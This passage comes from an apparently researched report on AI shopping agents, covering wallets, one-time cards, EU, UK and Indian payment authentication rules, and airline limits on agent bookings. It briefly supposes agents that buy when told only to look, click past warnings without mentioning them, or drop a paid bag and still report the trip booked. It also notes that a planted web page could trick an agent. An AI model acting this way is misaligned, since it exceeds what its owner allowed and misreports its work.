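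ChatGPT Wallet should prevent the shirt purchase more simply, because the agent can't pay until the user approves the order with a fingerprint or similar check. The gap would matter more once users could approve purchases in advance, because a limit of 100 dollars a week for clothes would permit the shirt even if the user had told the agent that day only to look.

Link's one-time cards add Stripe as another party between the shop and the customer's bank. The shop has a record of a virtual card, the bank has a charge from Stripe, and Stripe has the approval that connects the two. In a dispute, the bank would need Stripe's record to establish what the customer had agreed to buy.

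US lawmakers and standards bodies have only begun to work on this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect every company involved. The National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to start with agents that work inside organisations and has left consumer agents from outside them for later.

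### What is available in November 2026

ChatGPT Wallet is open only to adults in the United States who pay for ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US-issued card. OpenAI wants to learn from this group and improve compatibility with businesses, banks and networks before expanding access. Link's agent tokens are also in use, but they don't work with every issuer, and one-time cards are used in some of the cases where they don't. Mastercard and Visa have both developed their systems, but neither has released figures on how many people pay this way.

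In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees US national banks, gave its examiners a new framework that places autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier. The framework doesn't prohibit these agents, but it gives cautious banks another reason to wait.

For now, a Chase customer who wants an agent to buy the suitcase can use Link's one-time card at a shop that allows agents. If the shop blocks the agent, or Chase declines Stripe's charge, the customer can still use the agent to find the suitcase, then pay for it themselves.

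## Payer authentication required by law: the EU, the UK and India

For many electronic payments, the law in the EU, the UK and India requires cardholders to prove that they agree to the payment. An issuer there that is willing to serve AI agents may still have to stop an agent's purchase until the owner authenticates, unless the payment qualifies for an exemption. In the United States, issuers such as JPMorgan largely decide for themselves when a cardholder must authenticate an online payment.

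### Two proofs for one amount and one payee

EU law calls this requirement strong customer authentication. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) and have applied since September 2019. They bind banks, card issuers and other payment service providers. The UK's version is in the Handbook of its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

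When a payer starts an online payment, the provider must ask for at least two proofs. Each must be something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The proofs must be independent, so that defeating one doesn't weaken another. Both can involve the same phone if the provider guards against tampering.

If the proofs are valid, the provider generates a single-use authentication code, which the payer may never see. For an online payment, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a rule called dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer both details, and changing either one invalidates the code.

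Suppose a traveller uses a fingerprint to approve a payment of 380 euros to an airline. A thief who intercepts the resulting code can't use it to take 3,800 euros or to redirect the 380 euros to another account. But if the fare rises to 395 euros before the payment is complete, the traveller has to authenticate again, because the code doesn't work for the new amount.

Retrying doesn't help an agent much. After a failed attempt, the provider must not reveal which proof was wrong, and it must block further attempts after no more than five consecutive failures. Stripe sets a stricter limit of three.

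### Approving a trip before the agent has found it

Dynamic linking ties each authentication code to a specific payee and amount, so an owner can't approve a payment until the agent has found something to buy. Suppose an owner asks an agent at breakfast to book a weekend away for under 600 euros and wants to approve the payment then. The agent hasn't chosen an airline, so the bank has no payee or amount to show the owner and can't generate a valid code. The agent finds the right flight at three in the afternoon, when the owner is in a meeting and may not be able to approve the payment.

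A spending cap doesn't solve this. A limit of 600 euros is a maximum rather than an amount, and it doesn't name a payee.

The regulation is more flexible in two cases. If a payer agrees to let the provider block an exact sum on a card, for example because the final bill isn't known yet, the code is tied to that sum. A payer can also approve a batch of online payments with one code, tied to their total and to the named payees. An agent could in principle put together a trip with a 380-euro flight and a 220-euro hotel, then ask the owner to authenticate once for 600 euros. The owner would still have to wait until the agent had chosen both, and a 10-euro rise in the fare would change the total. Unrelated websites that send separate payment requests also generally have no way to combine them into a batch.

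An owner might instead give the agent everything it needs to authenticate alone, but the regulation makes this difficult. Providers must ensure that only the customer is associated with the passwords, devices and software used for authentication, and must reduce the risk that unauthorised people learn the password or use the phone.

The regulation doesn't mention software agents, and an owner could argue that an agent they chose is authorised. The requirement for independent proofs is harder to dispute. If an agent holds the password and can read the codes sent to the phone, anyone who tricks the agent gets both proofs at once.

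### Exemptions that could let an agent pay alone

The regulation allows providers to skip authentication for some payments. Five of these exemptions could matter to an agent that shops online:

| Exemption | Limits in the EU rules | What an agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-value payments | 30 euros per payment, and either 100 euros or five payments since the last authentication | Make a few cheap purchases from any seller |
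| Trusted payees | No limit on the amount | Buy from sellers the owner has already listed with the bank |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee | Continue a subscription after the owner authenticates the first payment |
| Low-risk payments | 100, 250 or 500 euros, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Buy from any seller if the payment looks normal |
| Corporate payment processes | No limit on the amount, but not open to consumers | Pay through a dedicated company system that the authorities accept |

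None of these exemptions gives the owner a right to pay without authentication, because a bank may ignore them and challenge every purchase. Sheikrojan writes in *What happens to payments when AI becomes the shopper?* that when an agent buys something away from the shop's own checkout, it isn't always clear which company should apply the exemption.

The list of trusted payees probably suits household agents best. The owner authenticates when adding a seller, and the agent can then order from that seller at any hour. If a planted web page sends the agent to a fake shop, the exemption doesn't apply, because adding the shop to the list requires the owner's authentication. The list resembles a merchant-locked card, except that the owner chooses the merchant beforehand. The law sets no maximum, so the owner would still want a spending cap.

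The exemption for recurring payments applies only when the amount stays the same. It covers a subscription at 12 euros a month, but the owner has to authenticate again if the price changes to 14. A weekly grocery order doesn't qualify if the total varies.

The largest low-risk payment that a provider can exempt from authentication depends on its fraud rate. It can exempt card payments of up to 100 euros if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of its online card payments. The limit rises to 250 euros at a fraud rate of 0.06% and to 500 euros at 0.01%. A provider that handles 1 billion euros of online card payments in a quarter can have at most 100,000 euros of fraud to exempt a 500-euro purchase.

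Each payment must also pass a real-time check. The provider can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending, unusual device information or an abnormal payer location. Muse works from a computer in the cloud, so an issuer that normally sees its customer's phone in Lyon could find the device or location unusual even when the order is genuine.

Fraud on exempt payments counts towards the provider's fraud rate. If that rate exceeds the limit for a range of payment amounts for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop exempting payments in that range, even for customers who have never used an agent. A bank close to the limit therefore has good reason to require authentication for agents' purchases until it knows how risky they are.

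The corporate exemption could be more useful to a company with its own purchasing system. Consumers must not be able to use the system, and the authorities must be satisfied that it is at least as secure as ordinary authentication. An agent's payments to approved suppliers through such a system might qualify, but probably not if the agent types a company card number into a public checkout.

### Payments that the merchant starts

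Strong customer authentication applies when the payer starts a payment. If a customer authorises an electricity company to charge a card each month, the customer normally authenticates when setting up the arrangement, called a mandate. The company starts the later payments, so the customer doesn't have to authenticate them.

Sheikrojan, who works for the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, argues that an agent's purchases don't fit neatly into either category, customer-initiated or merchant-initiated. The owner doesn't start the particular payment in person, but the merchant doesn't start it either.

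Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, reaches a firmer conclusion about the EU's planned replacement for the current rules. Under the text adopted by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, a purchase that an agent makes at its customer's request can't skip authentication as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), though payments under a standing mandate given to the merchant itself still can.

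If an owner tells an agent to buy coffee whenever the jar is nearly empty, the bank should treat each purchase as started by the payer. If the owner instead authorises a coffee shop to send a bag every month and charge for it, the shop starts the payments. The second arrangement avoids repeated authentication but leaves the agent with very little to do, because the owner has already chosen the seller.

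This is one specialist's reading of a text that isn't law yet, but it seems right because the agent acts for the buyer. If a purchase counted as initiated by the merchant merely because the buyer had sent software, any shopper could use software to avoid authentication.

The technology for standing mandates already exists. In *Delegated authentication*, Nolte, whose company Entersekt sells authentication products, describes a form of 3-D Secure that works while the cardholder is absent. The merchant contacts the issuer and refers to a mandate that the cardholder approved earlier. The issuer can compare the new payment with the mandate and approve it without another challenge. This gives the issuer better evidence, but a particular purchase may still legally need fresh authentication.

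### Prepaid cards and cards from outside Europe

Loading money onto a card in advance doesn't remove the need to authenticate. The European Commission's introduction to the regulation leaves anonymous payment instruments outside the requirement, but the ordinary rules apply once the provider has identified the holder under its contract or the law. A prepaid card from a company that checks its customers' identity is therefore no easier for an agent to use than a debit card.

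The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make clear that prepaid cards with no name printed on them count as payment instruments. The current definition leaves a gap because it refers to a "personalised" device.

Authentication is harder to predict when the card issuer or the shop is outside Europe. The rules bind European payment providers, so they don't require a US issuer to authenticate its cardholder. A US owner's agent might therefore buy from a shop in Berlin without the challenge a German cardholder would face. But the shop or its payment company can require 3-D Secure for every card, and a card that doesn't support it, such as one of Ramp's agent cards, may fail there. Conversely, a European owner's agent could try to buy from a US shop that doesn't use 3-D Secure, and the European issuer would have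 to decide whether to approve the charge without it.

### A 25-euro purchase and a 600-euro one

Suppose an agent in the EU buys coffee beans for 25 euros with a card capped at 600 euros in total. The price is under 30 euros, so the low-value exemption is available. The provider can track either the total spent or the number of payments since the owner last authenticated.

If the provider counts the amount spent, the exemption applies as long as earlier payments total no more than 100 euros. The agent can make five purchases of 25 euros, because the first four total exactly 100. The sixth needs another exemption to skip authentication, because the first five total 125. If the provider counts payments instead, the exemption covers six purchases. In either case, the count restarts when the owner authenticates, even if they do so for a purchase of their own.

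The agent may still be able to pay without authentication after it uses up the low-value exemption. A provider with a low enough fraud rate could exempt the sixth bag of coffee as a low-risk payment. The purchase could also be exempt if the owner had put the coffee shop on the trusted list. A provider that uses none of the exemptions would ask for authentication on the first purchase.

Suppose the agent tries to buy a 600-euro laptop from a shop it has just found. The price is above the highest ceiling for low-risk payments, the shop isn't on the owner's trusted list, and there is no mandate or recurring payment. The owner has to authenticate, even though the purchase is within the card's cap.

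A weekend trip for the same total could be treated differently. If the agent pays an airline 380 euros and a hotel 220 euros, a provider with a fraud rate of 0.01% or less could exempt both payments because each is under 500 euros. A provider with a rate of 0.06% could exempt only the hotel payment. With the first provider, the owner might spend 600 euros on the trip without authenticating, but would have to authenticate to buy a laptop at that price. The law assesses risk for each payment separately, so an owner who wants to limit the total has to rely on the spending cap.

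### Authenticating once, when the owner authorises the agent

In *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons suggests three ways to reduce the interruptions under the current rules. An owner could authenticate once and give the agent a token representing that authentication to use for later payments. The owner could also authenticate on their own device when signing up for the service and authorise the agent to act from then on. Or the owner could add preferred shops to the list of trusted payees.

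Freshfields adds that a token could expire after a set time and work only for certain purposes. The agent might also prove through a restricted connection that the owner had authenticated, without holding the password. These precautions would limit the damage from a leak, so a token that expires on Sunday and works only for travel is much safer to give an agent than a banking password.

A written exemption covers the trusted list, but the other two suggestions have to satisfy dynamic linking. An authentication on Monday can't produce a code for a 380-euro payment to an airline the agent doesn't choose until Thursday, even if the result is called a token. Authenticating once in advance could work if each later payment also qualified for an exemption, or if the owner had already approved the exact payee and amount. Otherwise it is hard to see how the provider would comply.

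Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes the same three routes and makes a similar objection more cautiously, saying that their sufficiency will depend on whether they satisfy the rules in substance as well as form. Freshfields also acknowledges that none of the current rules explicitly address authentication started by something other than a person, and says firms may need to ask regulators for guidance.

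An issuer can let another company authenticate its customers, which is called delegated authentication. Sheikrojan says this needs a formal agreement with the issuer and a company willing to accept liability, so an AI company can't arrange it just by putting a fingerprint button in its app. It would need agreements that cover many banks, or a card network that arranged them on its behalf.

Tilbury warns that asking for confirmation of every small action would make using an agent much like shopping by hand. The low-value and trusted-payee exemptions could already spare owners many of these confirmations for cheap or routine orders.

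### The EU's new payment regulation

The EU is replacing its current framework with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a new directive. The Council adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The chair of the European Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments. As of 19 November, Parliament still had to adopt it, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

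If approved, the regulation would enter into force on the twentieth day after publication and apply 21 months later, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If the EU published it on 1 February 2027, for example, most of it would apply from 21 November 2028. PwC Legal's *EU’s new payments framework* (2026) expects most of the detailed technical standards 12 to 18 months after entry into force. Companies would then have three to nine months to adapt before the regulation applies, a short time for systems that involve thousands of banks and merchants.

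The regulation keeps multi-factor authentication, clarifies the exemptions and addresses delegated authentication, according to Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners. Authentication must also be free and can't depend solely on a smartphone, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The smartphone rule helps people who don't have one, but it doesn't require providers to offer a method an agent can complete.

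If a technology company provides and verifies the proofs for a bank, the new rules require the two to have an outsourcing agreement. A technology company that fails to support authentication can be liable for the direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment, which is 600 euros for the laptop. An AI company that wanted to check its users' fingerprints on behalf of banks would probably need such agreements, so the new rules make the legal form of delegated authentication clearer but don't make it much easier to set up.

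Providers will also have to monitor payments for fraud before they go through, and a payer can get the full amount back if the provider didn't do this and the payment was fraudulent. Under the Council of the European Union's text, this monitoring should draw on the customer's normal habits, which an agent's payments may not match. But an unusual payment isn't automatically suspicious under the text, and the provider should contact the payer for information before refusing it. An agent that places six orders in a minute might therefore lead the provider to contact its owner, even if every order was exempt from authentication.

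Critics say the reform came too early to deal with agents properly. Signifyd, writing for the British Retail Consortium, argues that it still largely assumes a person is at the keyboard and leaves merchants to bear losses from purchases they can't see clearly. Signifyd sells fraud protection to merchants and employs Sheikrojan, so the two complaints are not independent.

The criticism is only partly fair. If Berryman's reading is correct, the new text does answer an important question about agents, because it requires their purchases to have authentication or a genuine exemption. Many AI companies would like an owner to be able to authenticate a budget and let the agent choose the sellers, but the text doesn't provide a way to do that.

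### What UK authorities have said about agents

The UK left the EU before this reform and is reforming its own rules. In July 2026, the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in financial services. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the review found the payment rules assume a person approves each transaction and don't yet suit an agent acting on a standing instruction. The review still found the overall framework sound.

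In a plan published on 14 July, the Treasury promised a "trust framework" for agent payments. A coming consultation on payment regulation will cover who is liable when an agent makes a payment, how to establish an agent's identity and how machines should authenticate to one another. In October the FCA said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, the authority their users delegate to them, accountability and the execution of payments, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Until these plans become rules, UK banks have to apply the existing ones.

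The Mills Review describes increasing degrees of independence for AI. At one level, the AI prepares a payment and the customer approves it, much as Link's customers do. At a higher level, the AI acts within agreed limits while the customer monitors the results. A standing budget works this way, and the current authentication rules suit it least.

The FCA also lets companies test AI with real customers under its supervision. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a trial that began in September with Trussell, a charity that supports food banks. A donor talks to an AI agent, which sets up a Direct Debit, an instruction that lets an organisation collect money from a bank account. The donor then confirms it in a checkout inside the chat. GoCardless has since added one-off payments.

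GoCardless, which processes Direct Debits, concludes that payments between bank accounts suit agents better than cards do. The trial better supports a narrower conclusion, that a person can set up and confirm a payment during a conversation with an agent. The donor was present to consent and already knew who would receive the money, so the trial did not test the difficulty that an unattended shopping agent would have.

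Liability may affect how often banks ask for authentication. Freshfields suggests that regulators could borrow from the UK's rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick someone into sending them money. The sender's payment provider must reimburse consumers in most cases, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the recipient's provider. If similar rules covered agents' mistakes, owners would be better protected, but banks would have a stronger reason to interrupt expensive purchases.

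### India's second factor and its limits for recurring payments

India required a second authentication factor for online card payments long before Europe did. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, updated the rules in September 2025, effective April 2026. Most digital payments need at least two different factors. Unless the payer uses a physical card at a terminal, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. A one-time code sent by text message is the familiar example, though the new rules also encourage other methods.

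An agent buying something online with its owner's card would therefore need more than a fixed PIN and password. One proof has to be new for each purchase, and it usually comes from the owner's phone.

Recurring payments are the main way to avoid repeated authentication. The customer authenticates when registering a mandate with a merchant and can set either a fixed amount or a maximum. Under limits that the Reserve Bank of India set in 2022 and 2023, later payments of up to 15,000 rupees (a little under 150 euros at late-2025 exchange rates) don't need another authentication. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The customer's provider gives at least 24 hours' notice of each charge so the customer can object.

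India's mandates are more flexible than the EU's exemption for recurring payments, because the amount can vary up to the maximum. They could work well for an electricity bill that an agent checks each month, but they are much less useful for groceries needed the same day, because the notice must come a day before the payment.

### Reserving money for an agent through UPI

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is India's system for instant payments between bank accounts, run by the National Payments Corporation of India. A payer normally approves each payment by entering a PIN on a registered phone. In December 2022, the Reserve Bank announced that UPI would let customers set money aside for a particular merchant, which could then collect it in several payments. The National Payments Corporation calls one version of this feature UPI Reserve Pay.

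Suppose a customer reserves 3,000 rupees for an online grocer and enters the PIN once. The money stays in the account, but the customer can't spend it elsewhere. An agent then orders groceries for 900, 1,200 and 700 rupees on different days, and the grocer collects each amount without another PIN. This leaves 200 rupees, so if the next order costs 400, the agent has to ask the customer to reserve more.

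A customer who reserves a sum authenticates the spending ceiling itself, whereas on a capped virtual card the ceiling and the authentication are separate. The bank has proof that the customer agreed to let this grocer take up to 3,000 rupees, and it can check each collection against that agreement, so the customer doesn't have to be present when the agent places an order.

The customer gives up some flexibility in return. As with a prepaid card, the money is tied up even if the agent never orders anything. Each shop would also need its own reservation, so an agent looking for the cheapest seller couldn't move the money from one grocer to another without the customer. UPI Reserve Pay therefore allows the price to be settled later, but the customer still has to choose the seller in advance.

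In October 2025, the National Payments Corporation, the Indian payments company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot for purchases through ChatGPT using UPI. The online grocer BigBasket and the telecoms company Vi were among the first merchants. The announcement described planned tests rather than results, so it isn't evidence that agents buy groceries reliably.

An agent that orders ten kilograms of onions instead of one can still pay for them if the total is within the reservation, as it could under a spending cap.

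## Booking and paying for a flight

Most of booking a flight is typing, which an agent does well. But an airline ticket names one traveller, so if the agent gets that person's details wrong, the ticket can be useless even if the price is right. Nobody checks the details against the traveller until check-in or the airport, where some airlines also ask to see the card used to pay.

| Step | What the agent can do alone | What a person may have to do |
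| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Compare routes and fares, if the website allows agents | Nothing |
| Account login | Use an account the owner has already opened | Enter a password or code |
| Passenger details | Type the name, date of birth and gender | Supply the correct details once |
| Payment | Enter a card number, within the cap | Approve the charge if the issuer asks |
| Check-in | Fill in the form, though airlines may forbid it | Declare what is in the bags |
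| Airport checks | Nothing | Turn up with an ID, and sometimes with the payment card |

### Getting into the airline's website

For Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a writer logged in to Southwest Airlines' website and then asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to book a flight. The agent selected the flight and fare class, filled in the personal details and paused for confirmation, as instructed. It then paid with the card saved in the account. An owner who wants a spending cap here has to replace the saved card with a capped one before the agent starts.

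Logins sometimes fail. In *AI Can Plan My International Trip*, Wu describes trying to book a long-haul flight a few days before departure. Air Canada locked Wu's frequent-flyer account, and Wu spent an hour on the phone without reaching a member of staff. Wu then switched to paying as a guest. An agent could also have tried that, but only a person could have answered the airline's questions about the account.

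United Airlines now restricts bookings by third-party AI agents, including those made through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the airline says that sharing passwords with outside assistants can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or use of miles.

United's new contract prohibits an agent from making or changing a booking even under the traveller's supervision, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice, except those made before 11 November. A traveller who had approved every detail could still lose the seat. Even after a full refund, the traveller might have to pay far more for a last-minute replacement, and the cap on the agent's card would not prevent that extra expense.

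United also has a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "another middleman". In CBS News's *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt said that flight searches cost airlines money and that United wants to avoid paying for a surge of AI searches. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents so far, so the ban is mostly preemptive.

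Reports differ on whether an agent may still look up fares on United's site. Small (2026) says it may in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, but Travel Noire says the site's terms require written permission first. An agent can avoid the problem by searching Google Flights or Kayak, where United's fares still appear, and leaving the purchase to its owner. Small adds that Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in certain circumstances, although Delta has also blocked agents.

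### Typing the passenger's name

US law requires airlines to collect certain details for Secure Flight, the government's programme for checking passengers against its watch lists. According to an archived Department of Homeland Security page, the programme covers flights into, out of and within the United States, and flights that cross the lower 48 states without landing.

Southwest Airlines' *What is Secure Flight?* explains that the airline must ask for each passenger's date of birth, gender and full name as it appears on their government ID. The airline then sends these details to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which compares them with lists such as the No Fly List. United Airlines' *Secure Flight* says the details must match the photo ID the passenger travels with.

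The traveller doesn't have to produce the ID at this stage. An agent that knows the details can type them. According to American Airlines' *TSA Secure Flight*, customers can instead save the details in their accounts, and the airline then adds them to every booking made while logged in.

Secure Flight, the watch-list check, is complete by the time the passenger receives a boarding pass, according to TSA's blog (2012). The document check happens later, when the passenger shows an ID at the checkpoint. An agent can therefore get its owner through the watch-list check but can't help with the document check.

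Airlines differ on when they need the details. Delta generally won't issue a ticket without them, while American requires all of them at booking only if the flight leaves within 72 hours. An agent that doesn't know a travelling companion's date of birth would have to ask for it before buying from Delta, but it could buy a ticket for next month from American and let its owner add the date later.

Mistakes at this step are easy to make and hard to notice. In Delta's system, a booking has two names, one that appears on the boarding pass and one that goes to the TSA. If they differ, Delta still issues the ticket, according to Delta Air Lines' *Secure Flight Passenger Data Program (SFPD)*, a guide for travel agencies. At check-in, however, Delta's website and app send the passenger to the airport. A kiosk there may accept a scan of the passenger's ID. If it doesn't, the passenger has to see a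 member of staff.

Delta's examples of mismatches look a lot like errors software would make. One booking has "Patty" in one field and "Patricia" in the other. In another, the names of two people travelling together are swapped. In a third, the placeholder name "John Smith" from a booking template is still in the field for the TSA.

Delta's comparison can't catch a mistake that appears in both name fields. If an agent learns from its owner's emails that she is called Katie and types "Katie" in both, the entries match. But the name on her passport is Catherine, and she may not discover the problem until someone checks the passport.

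Small differences in a passenger's name usually don't matter. Delta says a missing middle name or hyphen shouldn't cause trouble. PreCheck, which gives approved travellers faster screening, is stricter. The TSA says the name on the booking must exactly match the one on the traveller's application, including any middle name. If an agent leaves out the middle name, the traveller could miss the faster screening.

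### The payment page that froze

After the passenger's details are filled in, the agent enters a card number. The owner may then have to approve the charge, as EU, UK and Indian law often requires. Even then, the agent may be unable to determine whether it has bought a ticket.

Wu's payment page on Air Canada's website froze without showing a confirmation or an error, and no email arrived. A pending charge in the bank's app would have shown only that the payment was authorised, not that the airline had issued a ticket. Wu's advice is to stop clicking, check email and the bank record, and then ask the airline whether the ticket exists.

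A total cap of 600 dollars would stop an agent that retries too soon from buying a second 580-dollar ticket, but it can also block a legitimate second attempt. If the issuer is holding 580 dollars for a ticket the airline never issued, the owner has to use another card or wait for the hold to end.

Visa's *Air travel payments* (2024) says airlines have been hesitant to accept the virtual cards that travel agencies use, mainly because of the cost. The one-time cards from Stripe's Link also carry commercial fees, so airlines could object to them too.

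### When the airline asks to see the card

Under Delta's written policy, a purchaser may have to show the payment card and a photo ID, to prevent fraud. Someone using a stolen card number probably doesn't have the card itself. View from the Wing's *It’s 2025 — And Delta Is Still Stranding Passengers Outside The Country* (2025) describes a couple at London's Heathrow Airport who couldn't check in for their flight to Seattle because they had left the payment card at home. New tickets would have cost $6,000. A neighbour broke into their house and photographed the card, and Delta accepted the photos.

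Consumers' Checkbook published what seems to be the same traveller's own account. He had to swipe the card to begin at the kiosk. He and his wife had passports and driving licences to prove who was travelling, but Delta wanted evidence of who had paid.

A one-time card fails this test if the airline applies it literally, because the traveller has no physical card to swipe, show or have a neighbour photograph. The number may also have stopped working weeks earlier. Readers of View from the Wing asked what would happen with a virtual card number, and nobody could tell them. One reader, whose card the bank had replaced after fraud, eventually passed the check by showing an old statement. That might work for a virtual card too, but it depends on the person at the desk.

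An agent token is a little better because the charge goes to the customer's ordinary card, so the traveller has a card to show, even if its last four digits don't match the airline's record.

Airlines still make these checks in 2026. In July, the Japanese airline ANA said on its website that it may require the cardholder to show the card and a photo ID in person. ANA normally warns customers beforehand, but it may check last-minute bookings at the airport on the day of the flight. Fodor's *Delta Revives a Decades-Old Rule, Leaving Some Travelers With a Costly Surprise* names Turkish Airlines and Japan Airlines among those with similar warnings. In May, Your Mileage May Vary's *The One Credit Card You Should Always Bring to the Airport* (2026) said passengers without the card could well be denied boarding and might not get a refund.

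That blog also says airlines do this "all the time", while View from the Wing says Delta doesn't ask most customers. The airlines don't publish figures or explain which purchases look suspicious. Some warn customers at checkout. Thrifty Traveler reports that a customer buying a relative's flight from Morocco saw a notice from Delta that the traveller must present the card at check-in or be denied travel. An agent could click past such a notice without mentioning it, so its instructions should require it to stop there.

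Travellers who expect a check can pay with a physical card and take it with them. They can also book through a travel agency, which View from the Wing recommends because airlines hold agencies responsible for fraud. However, booking a Ryanair flight through the wrong agency leads to a different check.

### Ryanair's check on third-party bookings

Ryanair, a European low-cost airline, verifies passengers whose bookings seem to come from a travel agency that has no agreement to sell its flights. Ryanair complains that these agencies often enter their own email address, phone number and card instead of the customer's. Passengers can't manage their booking or check in online until they complete the verification.

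Ryanair's *Booking with Unauthorised Travel Agents* describes two methods of identity verification, both still available in October 2026. Express Verification costs 0.59 pounds or euros. The passenger photographs an ID and their own face, then performs some actions in front of the camera to prove they are really there. Standard Verification is free and requires pictures of the passenger's signature and ID. Both require a Ryanair account and a phone number.

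An agent can't do the live face check for the traveller. It could probably upload a stored signature and passport photo, but the owner would have to trust it with both. Passengers who don't verify online may have to go to Ryanair's airport desk at least two hours before departure and pay to check in there, according to Ryanair's *Verification Hub*.

Ryanair says customers who book on its own website don't need verification, and an AI agent that books there isn't a travel agency. But an agent that enters its own email address and an unfamiliar card would look much like the agencies Ryanair is trying to catch. Using the traveller's account, email and phone number should reduce the risk that Ryanair asks for verification.

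Using a one-time card doesn't prevent verification, because neither method involves showing the card. But Ryanair's customer service may later ask for the last four digits of the card used to pay, which the owner may never have seen if the agent used a one-time number. The agent should record those digits with the booking reference.

Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into Ryanair's verification process in October 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair’s use of facial recognition technology investigated by data regulator* (2024). Ryanair welcomed the inquiry and said both methods comply with EU data protection law. It also said the checks protect customers from agencies that overcharge them. That may be true, but the checks also make it less attractive to book through agencies, which compete with Ryanair for the same customers.

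### Declaring what is in the bags

Online check-in includes a safety declaration in which passengers must confirm that their bags don't contain dangerous goods. Ryanair says this declaration must be made by the passenger, or by a person they have authorised who knows them and what they have packed, "not a bot or third-party travel agent". An AI agent therefore couldn't check in for a passenger, even with her permission, although her husband could if he had packed her suitcase and she had authorised him.

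United gives the same reason for part of its ban, saying that check-in requires a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. Travel Noire points out that United hasn't claimed that federal regulators prohibit AI from booking tickets. United's argument is convincing for check-in, because an agent would tick the box without any information about what is in the suitcase, but it is a much weaker reason to stop an agent from buying the ticket.

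An agent can still remind its owner when check-in opens and list what the airline prohibits. The owner then spends perhaps a minute on the declaration.

### What booking services leave to the traveller

Most services in 2026 hand the decision back to the traveller before purchase. Southwest's plugin for ChatGPT, which launched on 6 October, finds and compares flights but sends customers to Southwest's website to pay.

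Tara, an assistant from the Indian travel agency Ixigo, leaves even more to the user. In The Business Times' *Last to board*, a reporter asked it to arrange a work trip to a conference in Mumbai for under 50,000 rupees (about $523). It suggested flights a week too early. The reporter then had to select the flight, enter personal details, choose seats and pay. Ixigo's co-founder Rajnish Kumar said that travellers want to review important decisions, and that doing so prevents wrong bookings and cancellation charges.

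The most automated example is a demonstration that Mastercard and three travel and payment companies announced on 12 November. An agent from one of them, Booked AI, found, paid for and ticketed a flight inside a conversation. Before the agent paid, the customer approved the exact booking and price, according to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*. The agent paid with a Mastercard agent token, and the payment would have failed if the details no longer matched what the customer had approved. The airline sold the ticket directly.

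The booking was real, but the service is not open to the public. The companies didn't name the airline or the price, or say when customers will be able to use it, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026).

TravelMole's *Mindtrip unveils end-to-end AI flight booking experience* (2026) reports that Mindtrip, a travel-planning company, launched a service in May that takes customers from search to booking in one chat and uses PayPal for payment. An airline can also offer its own agent, which it has no reason to block. Malaysia Airlines' agent, Mavis, handles booking tasks on the airline's website, app and email, according to OAG's *March 2026* (2026).

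Bain's *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings?* describes tests on the websites of several large airlines and two online travel agencies, and counts a booking as successful if the tool reached the payment page. Spending caps and a bank's request for a fingerprint apply only after that point, so these results don't show whether the tool could complete the payment. In a McKinsey survey cited by The Business Times, 90% of travel executives said their organisations used generative AI, but only 2% said they had deployed agents widely.

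In PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Needs Strong Verification to Unlock Safe, Scalable Commerce*, Cindy Turner, chief product officer of the payments company Worldpay, suggests that the consumer validate the trip before the final booking, because flights are expensive and risky purchases. Worldpay was promoting a system for identifying agents and recording customers' consent, which it advertised as adding no extra steps for shoppers, so her support for an extra step on flights is more persuasive.

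### A 580-dollar fare under a 600-dollar cap

Suppose Catherine Jones asks her agent to book a flight and gives it a card with a total cap of 600 dollars. The agent finds a fare of 580 dollars. US airlines must advertise the total price a customer has to pay for the ticket, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, so taxes shouldn't add anything. But baggage is optional, and Catherine wants to check a suitcase for 35 dollars, which brings the total to 615 dollars, 15 dollars over the cap.

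What happens next depends on how the airline charges for the bag:

| How the airline charges | One-time card capped at 600 dollars | Reusable card capped at 600 dollars in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 615 dollars at once | Declined, so no ticket | Declined, so no ticket |
| 580 dollars, then 35 | Ticket but no bag, because the card has closed | Ticket but no bag, because only 20 dollars remain |

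The cap has worked as intended in all four cases, and the problem is easy to fix if Catherine knows about it. She can raise the limit by 15 dollars, or she can pay for the suitcase with her own card after the agent buys the ticket. But an agent might instead drop the suitcase to stay within the budget and report that it has booked the trip.

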